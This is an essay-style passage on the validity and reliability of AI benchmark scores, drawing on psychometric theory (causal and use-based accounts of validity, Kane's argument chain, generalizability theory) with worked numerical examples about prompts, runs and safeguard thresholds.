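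The complaint about confusion is fair, but the reform has a benefit. If a test is valid and random error is its only fault, repeating the test can correct for that error. When the faulty grader tosses a coin for 99% of its verdicts, 1,250 runs can recover a difference between models that no number of runs would recover if it tossed a coin for all of them. Evaluators can often run an AI model many times, so they have a practical reason to ask whether capability affects the scores at all.

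This defence does not extend to the leisure-travel survey. Suppose that intelligence accounts for 1% of the variance in its results, other lasting influences such as inherited wealth for 79%, and random error for 20%. The results then correlate with intelligence at 0.10, and removing the random error through endless repetition would raise the correlation only to 0.11. The survey and the faulty grader both meet the minimal condition, and a single score from either is nearly worthless, but repetition helps only with the grader.

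A causal account could build this difference into its definition by requiring the attribute to be the main cause of differences in true scores. Random error would still leave validity intact, because it does not affect true scores. The leisure-travel survey would no longer count as an intelligence test. But whether an attribute is the main cause depends on the population. In the running example, capability accounts for 75% of the variance in true scores across the full range of models but only 43% among the closely matched ones. The benchmark would therefore be valid in one group and invalid in the other, although capability affects scores in the same way in both. The metre stick argument was meant to rule out results like this.

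### Can validity come in degrees?

Larroulet Philippi thinks no fixed threshold between the two extremes will work, because researchers need different things from a test. The Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, a widely used set of 17 questions, may be good enough to show that depression is more common in one region than in another. But it can mislead people who use it to judge a drug, because some of its questions are about sleep, and a drug that only helps patients sleep could appear to relieve depression.

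One response is to drop the threshold and treat validity as a matter of degree, so that a test is more valid the more strongly the attribute affects its scores. Borsboom held that causal relations do not come in degrees, but philosophers have proposed several measures of causal strength. Larroulet Philippi considers one by Ellery Eells. For a test with a yes-or-no result, it is the probability of a positive result when the attribute is present, minus the probability of a positive result when it is absent. This works out as:

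causal strength = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity is the proportion of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity is the proportion of people without it who test negative. On this measure, random error does lower validity. A perfect test has a strength of 1. If a random fault reverses 10% of its results, sensitivity and specificity both fall to 90% and the strength falls to 0.80. If the fault reverses half of them, the strength falls to zero because the results no longer depend on whether the person has the condition.

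Larroulet Philippi argues that treating validity as a matter of degree fails too, because tests can be strong in different ways. He compares three tests: one with 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity, one with the reverse, and one with 50% for both. Eells's measure ranks them equally, though they supposedly suit different purposes. This is a poor example because all three have a strength of zero. The first test, for instance, gives everybody a positive result whether or not they have the condition.

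The argument works with other numbers. A depression test with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 60% has a strength of 0.60, and so does one with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 100%. A negative result on the first test rules out depression because the test misses no cases, while a positive result on the second establishes depression because the test gives no false positives. Nobody can say which test is more valid without knowing whether the user needs to rule out depression or establish it.

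This shows that we cannot rank all tests on a single scale of validity, but we can still compare a test with a noisier version of itself. Anyone who has the original results can add the noise by tossing coins, and so can do anything that the noisier results would allow. The noisier version therefore cannot serve any purpose better, and it will serve many worse. So if validity comes in degrees, adding noise to a test's results can lower its validity but never raise it.

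### A causal link of sufficient strength

In *Rethinking psychological measurement*, Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) keep the causal account but reject the minimal condition. They argue that a valid measurement requires a causal relationship "of sufficient strength" from the attribute to the results. A high enough threshold would exclude the leisure-travel survey. It might also exclude a very noisy test, depending on how we measure strength.

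We could measure either the size of the effect, meaning how much the expected score rises when capability increases by a given amount, or the share of the variance in scores that comes from capability. The table applies both measures to the running example, with capability expressed in the points it would earn on its own.

| Scores | Rise in expected score per point of capability | Share of variance from capability |
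|---|---|---|
| One run, full range of models | 1 point | 60% |
| Average of four runs, full range | 1 point | 71% |
| One run, closely matched models | 1 point | 27% |
| Average of four runs, closely matched | 1 point | 38% |

The random error in this example doesn't change the size of the effect, so a threshold for effect size would leave validity intact. (The coin-tossing grader does reduce the effect, because it replaces correct verdicts instead of adding noise to a finished score.) But the size of an effect depends on the units, and an evaluator could make this one ten times as large by reporting scores out of 1,000. To decide whether an effect is strong enough, we have to compare it with something, most obviously the other variation in the scores, which includes random error.

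If the threshold were 65% of the variance, a single run across the full range of models would fail and an average of four runs would pass. Heavy noise could then make scores invalid even though capability still affected them. Such a threshold would also make validity depend on the population again, which the metre-stick argument was meant to avoid.

Higgins and colleagues also distinguish the validity potential of a procedure, such as a test, from the realised validity of concrete results, such as a particular set of scores. Borsboom applied the word "validity" only to tests. Under the new distinction, a benchmark can be capable of valid measurement even if a particular set of scores from it is not valid. With the threshold at 65%, the benchmark in the example has validity potential, which averages of four runs per model realise but scores from single runs do not. Among the closely matched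 models, capability would contribute only 43% of the variance even with unlimited runs, so the scores would still fall short of the threshold. Higgins and colleagues hope their distinction will encourage researchers to report evidence of validity for the particular samples they study.

### Do AI capabilities cause benchmark scores?

The causal account first requires that the attribute being measured exists. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, doubts that this condition can be met when the test-takers are language models. In humans, reasoning has at least a plausible connection to biological and cognitive mechanisms, but Freiesleben finds it unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute rather than behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. If there is no such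 attribute, then on the causal account no benchmark can validly measure it, even if evaluators reduce random error by averaging many runs.

Defenders of the causal account could appeal to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal components. If researchers found components that produced successful reasoning across many kinds of task, they would have good evidence that reasoning is a real cause of scores. Freiesleben considers the existing results too fragmentary for this. They mostly concern narrow matters, such as how a model handles Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition.

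Freiesleben also considers two fallback positions for defenders of the causal account. They could stop claiming that benchmarks measure capabilities in language models, but Freiesleben finds this too restrictive because talk of capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do. Or they could identify a capability with the behaviour itself, but one kind of behaviour does not generally cause another. For example, a model that does well on reasoning tasks may also do well on tasks about other people's beliefs, but neither success causes the other. Without causes, the account becomes very similar to Cronbach and Meehl's network of expected correlations, which is the approach Freiesleben recommends.

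Borsboom had already defended the causal account for attributes that consist of behaviour. Someone could rate how aggressive Donald Duck and Mickey Mouse are by counting aggressive acts in five randomly chosen minutes of film. Borsboom argues that even here we assume that the character's level of aggression across all the films is a real attribute and that it affects the count in the sample. By analogy, a model's capability could be its success rate on all tasks of a certain kind, and a benchmark would be a sample of those tasks. But an average does not cause the individual results that make it up. A benchmark can estimate the success rate, as an opinion poll estimates public opinion, even though the success rate does not cause the score.

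A better reply is that the causal account does not require a separate reasoning component. A language model's trained parameters and the computation they carry out cause its answers. On Eronen's definition, we can treat something as a cause if we have a coherent idea of how to change it, and developers change models' capabilities all the time. They can give a model more training and run the same benchmark before and after, with far more control than psychologists have over people. But it is difficult to change only the capability. For example, extra training on mathematics problems may also make a model more familiar with the benchmark's answer format. To separate the two effects, a developer could train another copy of the model on trivial problems in the same format and compare the gains.

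It is harder to establish that a word such as "reasoning" refers to a single cause. Eronen discusses impaired concentration, a psychiatric symptom that can mean a blank mind, intrusive thoughts or drifting off topic. Eronen argues that if these are different phenomena with different causes and effects, a questionnaire that treats them as one does not measure impaired concentration at all, though it may pick up one or more of the narrower phenomena.

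Correlations cannot settle the question, because different causal structures can produce the same pattern. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others. A single general ability would explain this, but so would several abilities that strengthen one another as a person develops. Likewise, the overlap that Desai and colleagues found between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks could come from one broad capability that both kinds of benchmark measure, or from several capabilities that tend to improve together as developers build larger models.

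Some scores are not meant to reflect a single cause. Suppose a leaderboard averages results in mathematics, coding and general knowledge into one figure. Borsboom would count this figure as an index, like the measures of socioeconomic status built from salary, education and neighbourhood. The choice of components is a matter of convention and usefulness. The question of validity applies only to the individual components. For example, we can ask whether the mathematics score measures mathematical ability.

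## Does random error matter if validity belongs to the use of a score?

On the causal account, a benchmark is valid even if its grader reaches 99% of its verdicts by coin toss. Validity in this sense is little help to a developer who must decide from one run whether a model needs extra safeguards. On use-based accounts, validity belongs to the conclusions or decisions that people base on the scores. Larroulet Philippi's depression tests also suggested that use matters, since which test was better depended on what the user needed to know.

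Samuel Messick gave this view its best-known form in 1989, when he defined validity as "an integrated evaluative judgment" of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions based on test scores. AERA, APA and NCME adopted a similar definition in the Standards. The 2014 edition, which is still current, defines validity as how well theory and evidence back a particular interpretation of the scores for the use somebody proposes. The three associations have appointed a committee to revise it (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024), and in 2026 AERA and NCME were still asking their members to comment on proposed changes.

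Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, traces the emphasis on use partly to American civil rights cases. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that used intelligence tests to choose employees for better jobs. The tests disproportionately excluded Black workers, and the company had no evidence that the scores were related to job performance. The Court held that a test must measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". Even a good measure of intelligence could therefore be invalid for choosing staff.

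### From an answer to a decision

The psychometrician Michael Kane turned this definition into a procedure. Anyone proposing a use for a test writes out the reasoning from the answers to the decision, then looks for evidence for each step. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model whose hacking capability reaches 50 points on a benchmark, and a new model scores 52.

| Kane's name for the step | What the developer concludes | How the conclusion could be wrong |
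|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The model's answers earn 52 points | The grader accepted failed attacks |
| Generalization | The model's expected score is at least 50 | This was a lucky run |
| Extrapolation | The model could break into similar real systems | The model had memorised the benchmark's solutions |
| Decision | The model should have the extra safeguards | The safeguards do not stop misuse |

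Random error threatens generalization, the step from one observed score to the score expected over repetitions. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on Kane's approach, lists internal consistency and agreement between raters as evidence for this step. Kane compares the validity argument to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, so strong evidence for extrapolation cannot make up for a score that is mostly random error. Reliability is therefore part of the case for validity. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, likewise counts generalizability as one of six aspects of validity.

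But reliability supports only one of the four steps. Shepard describes Kane's example of a college that uses an algebra test to place students in calculus or a remedial course. The college has to assume that calculus requires algebra, that the test covers the right algebra, and that the remedial course teaches it. It also has to assume that high scorers would not do better in calculus if they took the remedial course first. If they would, the college should send everyone to the remedial course, however reliable the test is.

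Evidence of reliability must also come from the kind of repetition that matters for the score's use. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, imagine an admissions test whose users want to know whether candidates would keep their rank order on different questions, possibly on another day. A reliability coefficient calculated from a single sitting leaves out differences between days, so it will probably make the ranking look more dependable than it is. They hold that no definition of a repetition is correct for every purpose, because it depends on how people will use the scores.

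### One benchmark, two uses

Suppose that the model's true score is 46 and equals its capability, so that the only error is random. The model is below the threshold of 50 and does not need the safeguards. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard error of 4 points, the threshold is one standard error above the true score, and the model will score above it 16% of the time. If the developer averages four runs, the standard error falls to 2 points and the chance of this mistake falls to 2%.

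Now suppose a government office uses the same benchmark to follow the average score of 100 models. If the models' errors are independent, they largely cancel out, and random error in the average is only 4/√100, or 0.4 points. If the models are also a random sample from a larger group whose true scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, extra runs would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from which models are in the sample. The average has a standard error of 0.89 points with one run per model and 0.82 with four. Single runs can therefore be good enough for the office but too noisy for the developer, even though each score has the same standard error in both cases.

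Even for the developer, the effect of random error depends on how close a model is to the threshold. A model with a true score of 30 will almost never score above 50, but one with a true score of 49 will do so on 40% of single runs and 31% of four-run averages.

Many such mistakes can occur even when the reliability coefficient is respectable. In the running example, scores from one run have a reliability of 0.80. If the threshold is at the group average and scores are normally distributed, about 15% of models will land on the wrong side of it. Averaging four runs raises reliability to 0.94 but still leaves about 8% on the wrong side. Sijtsma similarly argues that important decisions about individuals require long psychological tests, because a ten-item test with well-chosen items can have good reliability while its scores remain too imprecise near the cut-off.

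### How much error can a decision tolerate?

Whether a 16% chance of error is acceptable depends on the consequences of a mistake. The Standards call for more precision when a decision is hard to reverse, and accept less when other information can correct a mistake. Similarly, for factory inspections, Phillips and Krystek's *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis* treats estimating a measurement's uncertainty as a technical task, but choosing the rule for accepting or rejecting a product as a business decision, because it involves costs.

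If our developer considers it much worse to miss a dangerous model than to add unnecessary safeguards, it can apply the safeguards at a score somewhat below 50. Suppose it accepts at most a 5% chance of missing a model whose true score is exactly 50. The cut-off then has to be 1.645 standard errors below 50.

| Runs averaged | Standard error | Score at which safeguards apply | Chance of unnecessary safeguards for a model with a true score of 46 |
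|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 43.4 | 74% |
| 4 | 2 | 46.7 | 36% |
| 16 | 1 | 48.4 | 1% |

The chance of missing the dangerous model is 5% in every row. With more random error, the developer has to restrict more harmless models to keep that chance at 5%. The developer can weigh the cost of those restrictions against the cost of more runs. An evaluator who knows neither cost can calculate the percentages but cannot say how many runs are enough.

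### When less random error makes the wrong verdict more likely

So far the true score has equalled the capability. Suppose instead that a model's capability is 54, above the threshold of 50, but the evaluator uses a weak prompt that lowers its score by 6 points on every run, so its expected score is 48. With a standard error of 4, the model scores below 50 on 69% of runs, and the developer wrongly concludes that the model doesn't need safeguards. Cutting the standard error to 2 raises the chance of this mistake to 84%, and cutting it to 1 raises the chance to 98%.

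The verdict gets worse because only random error ever lifted the score above the threshold. Reducing that error can also make the usual 95% interval exclude the model's capability, which is 54. If the average is exactly 48, a standard error of 4 gives an interval from about 40 to 56, which includes 54, but a standard error of 2 gives an interval from about 44 to 52, which does not. The evaluator then has better evidence about the expected score under the weak prompt and may mistake it for better evidence about the model's capability.

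This is not a reason to prefer noisy tests, because a developer who relied on the noise would be right on 31% of runs and could not tell which ones. The remedy is a better prompt. If it raises the expected score to 54, reducing the standard error from 4 to 2 helps again, cutting wrong verdicts from 16% of runs to 2%.

Systematic error does not always matter either. If the weak prompt lowers a model from 70 to 64, the verdict is still correct. On a use-based account, then, either kind of error, random or systematic, lowers validity if it could change the conclusion somebody wants to draw. By contrast, the common view is that only systematic error lowers validity, and Borsboom's is that neither kind does unless it breaks the causal link altogether.

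### Can there be validity without reliability?

The education researcher Pamela Moss argued in a 1994 article that there can be validity without reliability. She used "reliability" to mean consistency among independent observations that testers treat as interchangeable, such as the marks of two raters who do not consult each other. Some good assessments do not use independent, interchangeable observations. Members of a committee that appoints a lecturer read each candidate's whole file, use what they know about the post, and argue until they decide. If two members disagree, they go back to the file rather than simply average their opinions. Moss thought that insisting on measurable consistency would discourage this kind of judgment, which can draw on evidence that a standardised test leaves out.

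Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, replied that the answer depends on what "reliability" means. If it means only a KR-20 coefficient or a correlation between raters, Mislevy agrees with Moss, because such figures suit some problems and not others. Suppose a benchmark's tasks require unrelated skills and each model solves the same tasks on every run. KR-20 will be about zero, because success on one task does not predict success on another, yet a second run will reproduce every model's score exactly. Someone who cares only about those tasks can ignore the coefficient, but it matters to anyone who treats them as a sample of a wider field, because another sample might rank the models quite differently.

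But Mislevy holds that validity requires reliability if "reliability" means the credibility of the evidence for the intended conclusion. People who uncritically accept evidence that may be misleading or unrepresentative can reach a correct conclusion by coincidence, but not a valid one. The developer with the weak prompt is in this position whenever a lucky run lifts the model above 50, because the verdict is then correct but based on poor evidence.

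Moss and Mislevy therefore agree about the coefficients. It is less clear whether the appointments committee must show that another committee would reach the same decision. On a use-based account, it should have some reason to think so. If another equally qualified committee would often choose someone else from the same files, the claim to have found the best candidate is weak. Discussion within one committee cannot reveal this, because its members end up with a single shared judgment. They could test the decision without producing a coefficient by asking an outsider to read the files independently.

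### Is this account of validity too broad?

If validity covers every inference and action based on a score, it is hard to know when an evaluator has gathered enough evidence. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, reports the criticism that test developers cannot learn from Messick's unified account where to start or stop looking for evidence.

Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, goes further and argues that the definition joins the question of what scores mean with the question of whether people should use them for a given purpose, and that nobody can answer the two together. A school might ask whether a biology test measures knowledge of the syllabus, and also whether pupils should have to pass it to graduate. If the requirement led more pupils to drop out, that would matter for the second question but not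 the first. Cizek would keep the word "validity" for the meaning of scores and use "justification" for their use. As evidence that the two do not combine, Cizek points out that nobody has produced the integrated judgment Messick described.

Shepard replies that Kane's procedure supplies the missing guidance. Once the steps are written out, researchers can see which claims matter most and are most open to doubt, and study those first. If they can run only one or two studies, they should choose them to test the most important claims, not because the data are easy to collect. Some aspects of a test's use, such as its price, are not matters of validity. Shepard also thinks Cizek is wrong to expect a single publication to contain the whole judgment, since it can emerge from a programme of research, as it did for the use of intelligence tests to place children in special education.

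Cizek's distinction between the meaning of a score and its use is helpful for random error. The standard error helps to show whether a score of 52 means that the expected score is above 50, but whether a 16% risk of error is acceptable depends on how the score will be used. An evaluator who considers only meaning therefore can't call the benchmark precise enough, because that depends on the decision. Shepard's reply also answers the complaint about breadth here. A developer with a threshold of 50 and a score of 52 should look into random error before almost anything else, while one with a score of 90 can move on to the other steps.

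### Chains of inference about AI benchmarks

Different organisations often supply the evidence for different steps of an argument about an AI model. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) argues that good evidence for each step does not guarantee a good argument overall. Reynolds writes about "projectibility", meaning whether evidence warrants extending a conclusion from observed cases to a specified set of unobserved ones.

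In one of Reynolds's hypothetical examples, a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions when it receives the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own sources. Even so, if the product overlooks a decisive court ruling in 20% of its drafts, a fifth of the final documents will be defective, because the lawyers checked only the citations in front of them. More runs of the benchmark would not reveal the problem, because the benchmark did not test searching.

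Even when the steps fit together, uncertainty in one carries over to the next. Suppose that 20% of drafts contain a defect and that reviewers miss 10% of the defects, so that 2% of final documents are defective. Each percentage has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and the errors are independent. A firm will approve the product only if it is 95% confident that at most 3% of final documents are defective. If it treats the reviewers' 10% miss rate as exact, the upper limit is about 2.5% and it approves the product. If it includes the uncertainty in both percentages, the limit is about 3.1% and it cannot yet approve.

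Reynolds applies the same 3% tolerance to an invented study in which a law firm skips the benchmark and checks 200 final documents of each kind. For one kind of request, 1 document in 200 is defective, the upper limit is 2.35%, and the evidence supports using the product. When irrelevant cases are added to the search results, 2 in 200 are defective and the upper limit is 3.11%, so the result is inconclusive. For another kind of request, 18 in 200 are defective, and even the lower limit of 5.90% exceeds the tolerance. Only the inconclusive case needs more data. If the firm checked 400 documents and again found 1% defective, the upper limit would fall to about 2.3%.

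The firm can decide whether to use this product for these requests without knowing whether the benchmark predicts legal work or answering Freiesleben's question of what a capability such as reasoning is. Such a study leaves both questions open, the first because the firm tested only one product.

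## When is variation noise, and when is it bias or part of the capability?

A model that always solves the same 64 items on a 100-item benchmark scores 64% on every run, so its score has no random error. Suppose the evaluator instead draws 100 new items for each run from a large pool, and the model can solve 64% of the pool. The score will then vary with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, because some sets contain more items that the model can solve. The amount of random error for the same model therefore depends on what the evaluator counts as repeating the test.

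*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on a wider population of similar questions. Reporting 64% with no margin of error is correct for benchmark accuracy but overstates how precisely the evaluator knows generalized accuracy.

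### What counts as a repetition?

A reliability coefficient describes agreement between repetitions, so a test has a separate reliability for each definition of a repetition. Brennan (2004), in *Some Perspectives on Inconsistencies Among Measurement Models*, concludes that the investigator always helps decide what error is, often without noticing. Error here means whatever differs between the repetitions the investigator has in mind, rather than a mistake.

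Investigators can reduce error by holding a condition constant, but this narrows the conclusions they can draw. In Brennan's example, a scientist measures every object with the same ruler. The measurements agree better than they would with several rulers, but the scientist's conclusions now apply only to measurements made with that ruler.

The choice may also be built into a statistical method. Item response theory, which relates the chance of solving an item to the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty, usually treats the items as fixed. Brennan notes that this makes its standard errors smaller, other things being equal, than those from methods that allow for a new selection of items. AI evaluators increasingly use this theory, so an error bar may be narrower only because the method assumes that a repeat of the test would use the same items.

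### From similar methods to different ones

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treated reliability and validity as the two ends of one scale. Both are agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait, but the methods are as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. The correlation between two halves of a test, for instance, is a little closer to validity than the correlation between a test and an immediate retest, because the halves contain different items.

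A benchmark's makers could move along this scale by rerunning the same items, then rewording them, then changing the answer format, and finally watching the model do real work. Nothing on the scale marks where unreliability ends and invalidity begins. In the earlier example of one capability tested in two formats, scores correlated at 0.80 between runs and 0.60 between formats.

Campbell and Fiske used data from a 1934 study of schoolchildren to show how much the method of measurement can matter. Pupils rated one another's courtesy, honesty and other traits, and took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The courtesy ratings had a reliability of 0.82 and correlated at 0.74 with the honesty ratings, but at only 0.13 with the association test's courtesy scores. Random error explains part of this low correlation, since the test's courtesy scores had a reliability of just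 0.28, but correcting for attenuation raises it only to about 0.27. Most of the consistency in the ratings seems to have come from the pupils' general opinions of one another.

Whether something belongs to the trait or to the method depends on what the tester wants to measure. A tendency to agree with any statement distorts an attitude questionnaire, but a psychologist who studies acquiescence is trying to measure that tendency. Similarly, a model's tendency to agree with the user distorts a test of factual knowledge that contains leading questions, but it is the trait that a sycophancy benchmark is meant to measure.

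Borsboom counts agreement between methods only as evidence of validity. Someone who shares this view can still use the scale, because using it requires an evaluator to specify how much a repetition may differ from the original measurement.

### Generalizability theory

In 1957 Lee Cronbach, who had co-written the proposal to validate tests through networks of expected correlations, began a handbook of measurement. His team set aside a few weeks for reliability, which they believed was already well understood. Brennan recounts that they never got past that topic. In 1972 they published generalizability theory, which replaces the classical model's single error term with a separate term for each measurement condition that could have been different.

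The evaluator first chooses the object of measurement, the thing whose differences the scores should reveal. In most capability evaluations, this is the AI model. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) instead uses AI models as the measuring instruments. Its object of measurement is an observation as scored on a particular item, and the choice of model is a facet. Differences between models, which are the main result on a leaderboard, therefore count as error in that study.

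Next, the evaluator lists the facets and decides whether each is random or fixed. A facet is random if the conditions in the study stand for a wider set, and fixed if every repetition would use the same conditions. For example, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) compared human and AI raters on the writing of 30 people. Tasks and raters were random facets, since another version of the exam could use different ones. The two task types were fixed, because every version would include both.

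Suppose an evaluator wants to compare models on a benchmark and can present its items with many different prompts. Every model takes the benchmark with every prompt, and does so several times. Each score is then a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + prompt effect + model-by-prompt effect + run effect

The prompt effect is how much a prompt raises or lowers all models' scores on average. The model-by-prompt effect is the additional gain or loss for a particular model with a particular prompt. Suppose model A scores 60 with one prompt and 50 with another, while model B scores 50 and 56. Model A and the first prompt each average 55, one point above the overall average of 54, so we would expect A to score 56 with that prompt. It scores 60, so its model-by-prompt effect is 4 points. Such effects can reverse a ranking, and here A scores higher than B with the first prompt but lower with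 the second. The run effect is the change in score when the same model is run on the benchmark again with the same prompt.

The variance of each effect is a variance component. A generalizability study, or G study, estimates these components. Suppose the evaluator tests many models with five prompts and two runs per prompt. An analysis of variance produces a figure called a mean square for each source of differences, and each mean square combines the components in a known way.

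| Source | What the mean square contains | Mean square | Resulting component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | run variance | 10 | 10 |
| Model-by-prompt | run variance + 2 × model-by-prompt variance | 30 | (30 − 10) / 2 = 10 |
| Models | the line above + 10 × model variance | 430 | (430 − 30) / 10 = 40 |

Each multiplier is the number of runs in the average, which is two for a model with one prompt and ten for a model across all five prompts.

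A decision study, or D study, then uses the components to predict how precise other designs would be. If prompts and runs are both random, the error variance in a model's average score is:

error variance = model-by-prompt variance / number of prompts + run variance / (number of prompts × runs per prompt)

The generalizability coefficient, the counterpart of reliability, is the share of the variance in these averages that comes from the models themselves:

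coefficient = model variance / (model variance + error variance)

| Design | Error variance | Standard error | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 1 run | 10 + 10 = 20 | 4.5 points | 0.67 |
| 1 prompt, 10 runs | 10 + 1 = 11 | 3.3 points | 0.78 |
| 2 prompts, 5 runs each | 5 + 1 = 6 | 2.4 points | 0.87 |
| 10 prompts, 1 run each | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.4 points | 0.95 |

The last three designs all use ten runs per model, but their coefficients differ because extra runs with the same prompt do not reduce the model-by-prompt variance. Even with unlimited runs, a design with one prompt would still have an error variance of 10 and a coefficient of 0.80.

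The formula leaves out the prompt effect because, like the lenient grader described earlier, it shifts all models equally. But a developer who compares one model with a fixed threshold needs the absolute error variance, which also includes the prompt variance divided by the number of prompts. If the prompt variance is 5, the error variance rises from 11 to 16 with one prompt and ten runs, but only from 2 to 2.5 with ten prompts.

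Psychologists use D studies to decide how many raters, items and occasions they can afford. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that when AI models do the work, expanding any facet means making more calls to a model, so an evaluator can trade one facet against another within a single budget. If new prompts cost nothing, each run should use a new one. If writing and checking a prompt costs as much as four runs, the best design in our example has two runs per prompt.

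### Hidden facets

If the evaluator has only one prompt, runs every model on it ten times, and later repeats the process with the same prompt, the two sets of averages will correlate at 0.98. The D study gave this design a coefficient of 0.78.

The difference comes from the model-by-prompt variance. A model that does unusually well with this prompt does so on both occasions, so the prompt's effect looks like ability. The evaluator sees 50 units of lasting differences between models and cannot tell that 10 of them belong to the prompt:

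(40 + 10) / (40 + 10 + 1) = 0.98

This figure is correct if the prompt is a fixed facet. A company whose product will always use this prompt can rely on the figure. But if the evaluator wants to compare the models in general, the prompt is a hidden facet, a condition that should vary but has only one value in the data. Brennan warns that reliability coefficients are then likely to be too high. The grader, the computer system that runs the model, and the tools available to an agent can also be hidden facets, and more runs under the same conditions will not reveal the effect of any of them.

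*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) shows how low a coefficient can be when evaluators let more conditions vary. The study tested models on four safety benchmarks with four scaffolds, which are the programs that organise a model's work on a task. It treated both scaffolds and benchmarks as random because it examined whether a model would keep its position if either changed. For the five models with complete data, the coefficient was 0.25. The projected coefficient for 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks was 0.51, which implies that error variance would fall to about a third of its original value. Tripling the benchmarks would achieve almost all of that reduction by itself.

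The disagreement between benchmarks is error only if they are all meant to measure one attribute, safety. One of them tests sycophancy, and someone who considers that a separate attribute would treat the benchmarks as fixed and conclude that the models have different strengths, not that the scores are imprecise.

The estimate is also very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.88, largely because five models are too few to estimate precisely how much models differ in general. Using few prompts causes the same problem. *Knowledge without Wisdom* treats three families of prompt as a sample of the strategies that people commonly use. If we estimate a variance from three normally distributed values, the 95% interval runs from about a quarter of the estimate to about 40 times it. Evaluators also usually write a few prompts that seem reasonable instead of sampling them at random, and if these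 prompts resemble one another, the estimated prompt variance will be too small. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* therefore recommends a small pilot study that varies what will vary in deployment, and treats the results as a diagnosis rather than a mechanical rule.

### Validity as accurate sampling

In 1982, Michael Kane used generalizability theory to build a sampling model of validity. In this model, an attribute is a disposition to perform in a certain way over a specified range of conditions, and its value is the average performance over that range. A score is valid to the degree that it estimates this average accurately, and reliable to the degree that repeated estimates agree.

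Suppose we define a capability as a model's average score over all reasonable prompts, and the variance components are those in the example.

| Design | Reliability | Correlation with the capability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 new prompts each time, 1 run each | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| The same prompt each time, 10 runs | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Standardising the prompt makes the scores slightly more reliable but considerably less valid. Kane had derived this general result from the model. When testers fix a condition, errors that would have averaged out over repetitions become systematic.

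On the sampling model, random error lowers validity because any error makes the estimate less accurate. The prompt effect also lowers validity, whether the evaluator sees it as noise between prompts or as bias from a single prompt. The evaluator therefore does not need to classify an error before deciding whether it matters, but does need to define the range of conditions. "All reasonable prompts" is not an adequate definition because it does not provide a list to sample from.

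### Lasting and passing causes

Generalizability theory measures how much scores vary with each facet but does not explain why. In *A causal theory of error scores*, Van Bork and colleagues (2024) treat the error in an item score as the combined effect of many causes specific to that item. Some are characteristics, which differ between test-takers, such as familiarity with a word in the question. Others are circumstances, which differ between occasions, such as a distracting noise.

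The distinction affects which variance each reliability coefficient counts as reliable. Suppose the 20 units of variance in the running example come from familiarity with individual questions instead of the format, because each model happened to see different questions in training. Two runs still correlate at 0.80, since the familiarity lasts. But internal consistency falls from about 0.80 to about 0.60, which is capability's share of the variance, because having seen one question does not help a model with another.

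In a retest, item-specific characteristics are counted as ability, whereas a coefficient from a single sitting leaves out differences between days, as Lee and Harris warned. *A novel way to quantify schizophrenia symptoms in clinical trials* cites evidence that such omissions can inflate reliability coefficients by up to 24%.

Characteristics of an AI model include what was in its training data and how its developer trained it to refuse requests. Circumstances include the random numbers that help choose its words, or a network failure that leaves it without a search tool. If a company changes the model behind an unchanged product name between two tests, the change is neither a characteristic nor a circumstance, because the second test is of a different model.

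A probability also means something different under each of the two kinds of cause. If models of a certain ability have a 60% chance of solving an item, that could mean that 60% of them always solve it and the rest never do, or that each of them solves it on 60% of runs. An evaluator can tell these cases apart by running each model on the item several times.

Errors caused by a prompt's wording can depend on both a characteristic of the model and a circumstance of the test. A model's weakness with a certain wording is a characteristic, because it lasts as long as the model does, but it affects the score only when a test uses that wording. The wording is a circumstance if the evaluator changes it between tests. The same weakness therefore produces a constant error if every test uses that wording and a varying error if only some do.

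### Why evaluators need a theory of capability

Jo and Wilson argue that nobody can say which variation is noise without first saying what a capability is. Theories developed for humans treat departures from ability as random. Jo and Wilson think this is often reasonable for people but wrong for AI models, whose performance shifts systematically with superficial changes. They therefore expand the classical model:

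item score = capability on the item + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

Settings include the temperature, and context includes any standing instructions to the model. An evaluator who tests only one wording can't separate the model's capability from the effect of that wording. An expected score of 48 could come from a capability of 54 and a wording that lowers the score by 6 points, or from a capability of 45 and a wording that raises it by 3.

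Jo and Wilson avoid this problem by assuming that the effects of wording average to zero over all the natural ways to phrase a question. An evaluator can then estimate capability by testing many phrasings of each question. Averaging over many questions with one phrasing each is not enough, because the same people usually write all of them, and their style may consistently favour some models.

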